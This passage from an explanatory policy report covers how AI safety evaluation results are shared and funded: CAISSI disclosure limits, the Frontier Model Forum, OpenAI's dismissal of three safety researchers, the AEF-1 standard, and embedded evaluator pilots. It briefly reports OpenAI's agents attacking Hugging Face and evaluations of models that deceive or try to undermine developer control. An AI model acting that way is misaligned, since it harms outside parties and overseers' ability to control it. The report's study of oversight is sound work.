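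| The British institute | CAISSI can share confidential details if the developer agrees, and classified ones if the two governments have arranged it | A clause in the testing agreement that names partner institutes |
| A consortium member | Membership gives no right to another company's results | A general warning that doesn't identify the model |
| The public | The developer may publish; CAISSI may be able to withhold the result for five years, or longer if it is classified | A publication date in the contract, or a law that requires a summary |

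The developer's consent would remove most of these obstacles, because most of the rules exist to protect its secrets. Classification is the main exception. But the developer may not want to consent, since disclosure could put off customers or attract lawsuits. It would have less to lose if it agreed before anyone knew the result. A testing agreement could let CAISSI warn other developers about a shared weakness as long as it left out the source.

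A rival developer could fix its own model if it knew which type of request got past the tested model's safeguards, and the public could judge the risk from a short summary. Neither would need the tested model's answers, which would mainly help someone trying to make a weapon.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers have their own channel for such warnings. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The developer in the example could use this agreement to warn five competitors without going through a government agency, but a company outside the forum might not be told.

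Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any of them led to a product fix. A public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers, but a yearly count of warnings and repairs would reveal much less and show whether companies use the agreement.

Rivals can also deal with each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Felstead thinks such direct arrangements allow deeper cooperation and more binding commitments than a forum does. But tests of released models come too late to keep weaknesses from reaching customers, and companies will be more reluctant to give a competitor access to unreleased models.

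### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employers' rules can restrict communication with evaluators more tightly than the law does. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with such an organisation.

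CNBC (2026) reported that two of the three, Balesni and Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He called this reason a pretext, and denied what he took it to imply, that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He had helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that all three urged OpenAI in a public letter to keep working with outside researchers, and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

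OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They wrote that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They added that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it was about to finish contracts with several assessors. The company generally keeps employment matters private and didn't want a public back-and-forth.

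The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The two sides seem to agree that contact with outside evaluators played a part, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules. Balesni's denial leaves room for dispute, because an account of a security incident can be sensitive without containing intellectual property. Either way, employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. Both sides would benefit from written rules on who may talk about what.

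### AEF-1 and the November agreements

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that evaluate AI models, published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including access, time and freedom to publish. Developers are not legally required to follow it, so its influence depends on evaluators insisting on it or at least reporting when a developer falls short.

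The clearest sign that AEF-1 is being used comes from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises that its final report will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Transluce is treating the standard as a template for disclosure and doesn't claim that its contract meets it.

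Transluce published the main terms of that contract. Its staff get six weeks inside OpenAI from early December to examine how well the company tests its models for behaviour such as deception. They may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access. It may also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

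If an evaluator on these terms found the chemistry weakness in an internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but couldn't publish the finding. This is a serious gap, because people inside a company can also misuse a model, and the model itself can cause trouble on the company's network.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI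 declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Apollo calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". It stops a company from passing off a restricted assessment as a complete one. But readers learn only that something is missing, and they can't judge how much it matters.

Critics objected most to the rules on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. The rule gives staff the clarity they lacked in October, but it also keeps employees from quietly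 reporting problems through the evaluators.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on much of what investigators examine. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

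OpenAI let METR set its own priorities within an assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), but acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Evaluators also need enough time. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often wrong or overconfident.

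Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic still keeps some information from the public, such as details of its training and computing power, and expects evaluators to give their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. METR's reports will show how well this works.

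### Who should pay the evaluators

Like a Common Criteria laboratory, an evaluator that developers pay has a reason to be lenient, since being strict could lose it customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed this concern to CNBC with the question "Is my business going to dry up?"

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

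Some non-profits refuse payment. Transluce takes none for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but METR does accept access to models and free use of them. It relies on contributions, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Few other evaluators could raise as much, and even METR still has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

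Evaluators funded by donations also face suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An evaluator whose donors already believe AI is dangerous may look biased to a developer, just as an evaluator paid by a developer looks biased to the public.

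A pooled fund would break the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's report. Large developers could afford it. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split METR's $71 million equally, each would pay about $12 million. Running the fund would be harder. If companies control it, they could still defund a strict evaluator by acting together, and if payment is voluntary, a company could stop contributing after a bad report. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid both problems, but it would need a law.

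An advantage of government funding is that developers can't withdraw it, though politicians still can. CAISSI's small budget, its frequent changes of leadership and the fears of political interference there show the risks of relying on government support.

Fathom, an American policy non-profit, proposes that the government license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet safety criteria. According to CNBC, two members of Congress included the idea in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom. In September, California enacted two laws, one that creates a framework for such organisations and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both.

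Although licensing doesn't by itself change who pays, it gives an evaluator something to lose by being lenient, provided someone checks its work and is willing to revoke the licence. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. They would also make evaluators disclose their financial relationships, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for favourable terms, and require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. These rules would cost much less than a public fund, but a waiting period could be hard on a field with so few experts.

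None of the funding schemes would guarantee access. Even an evaluator with a large endowment would need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, as the British and American institutes do.
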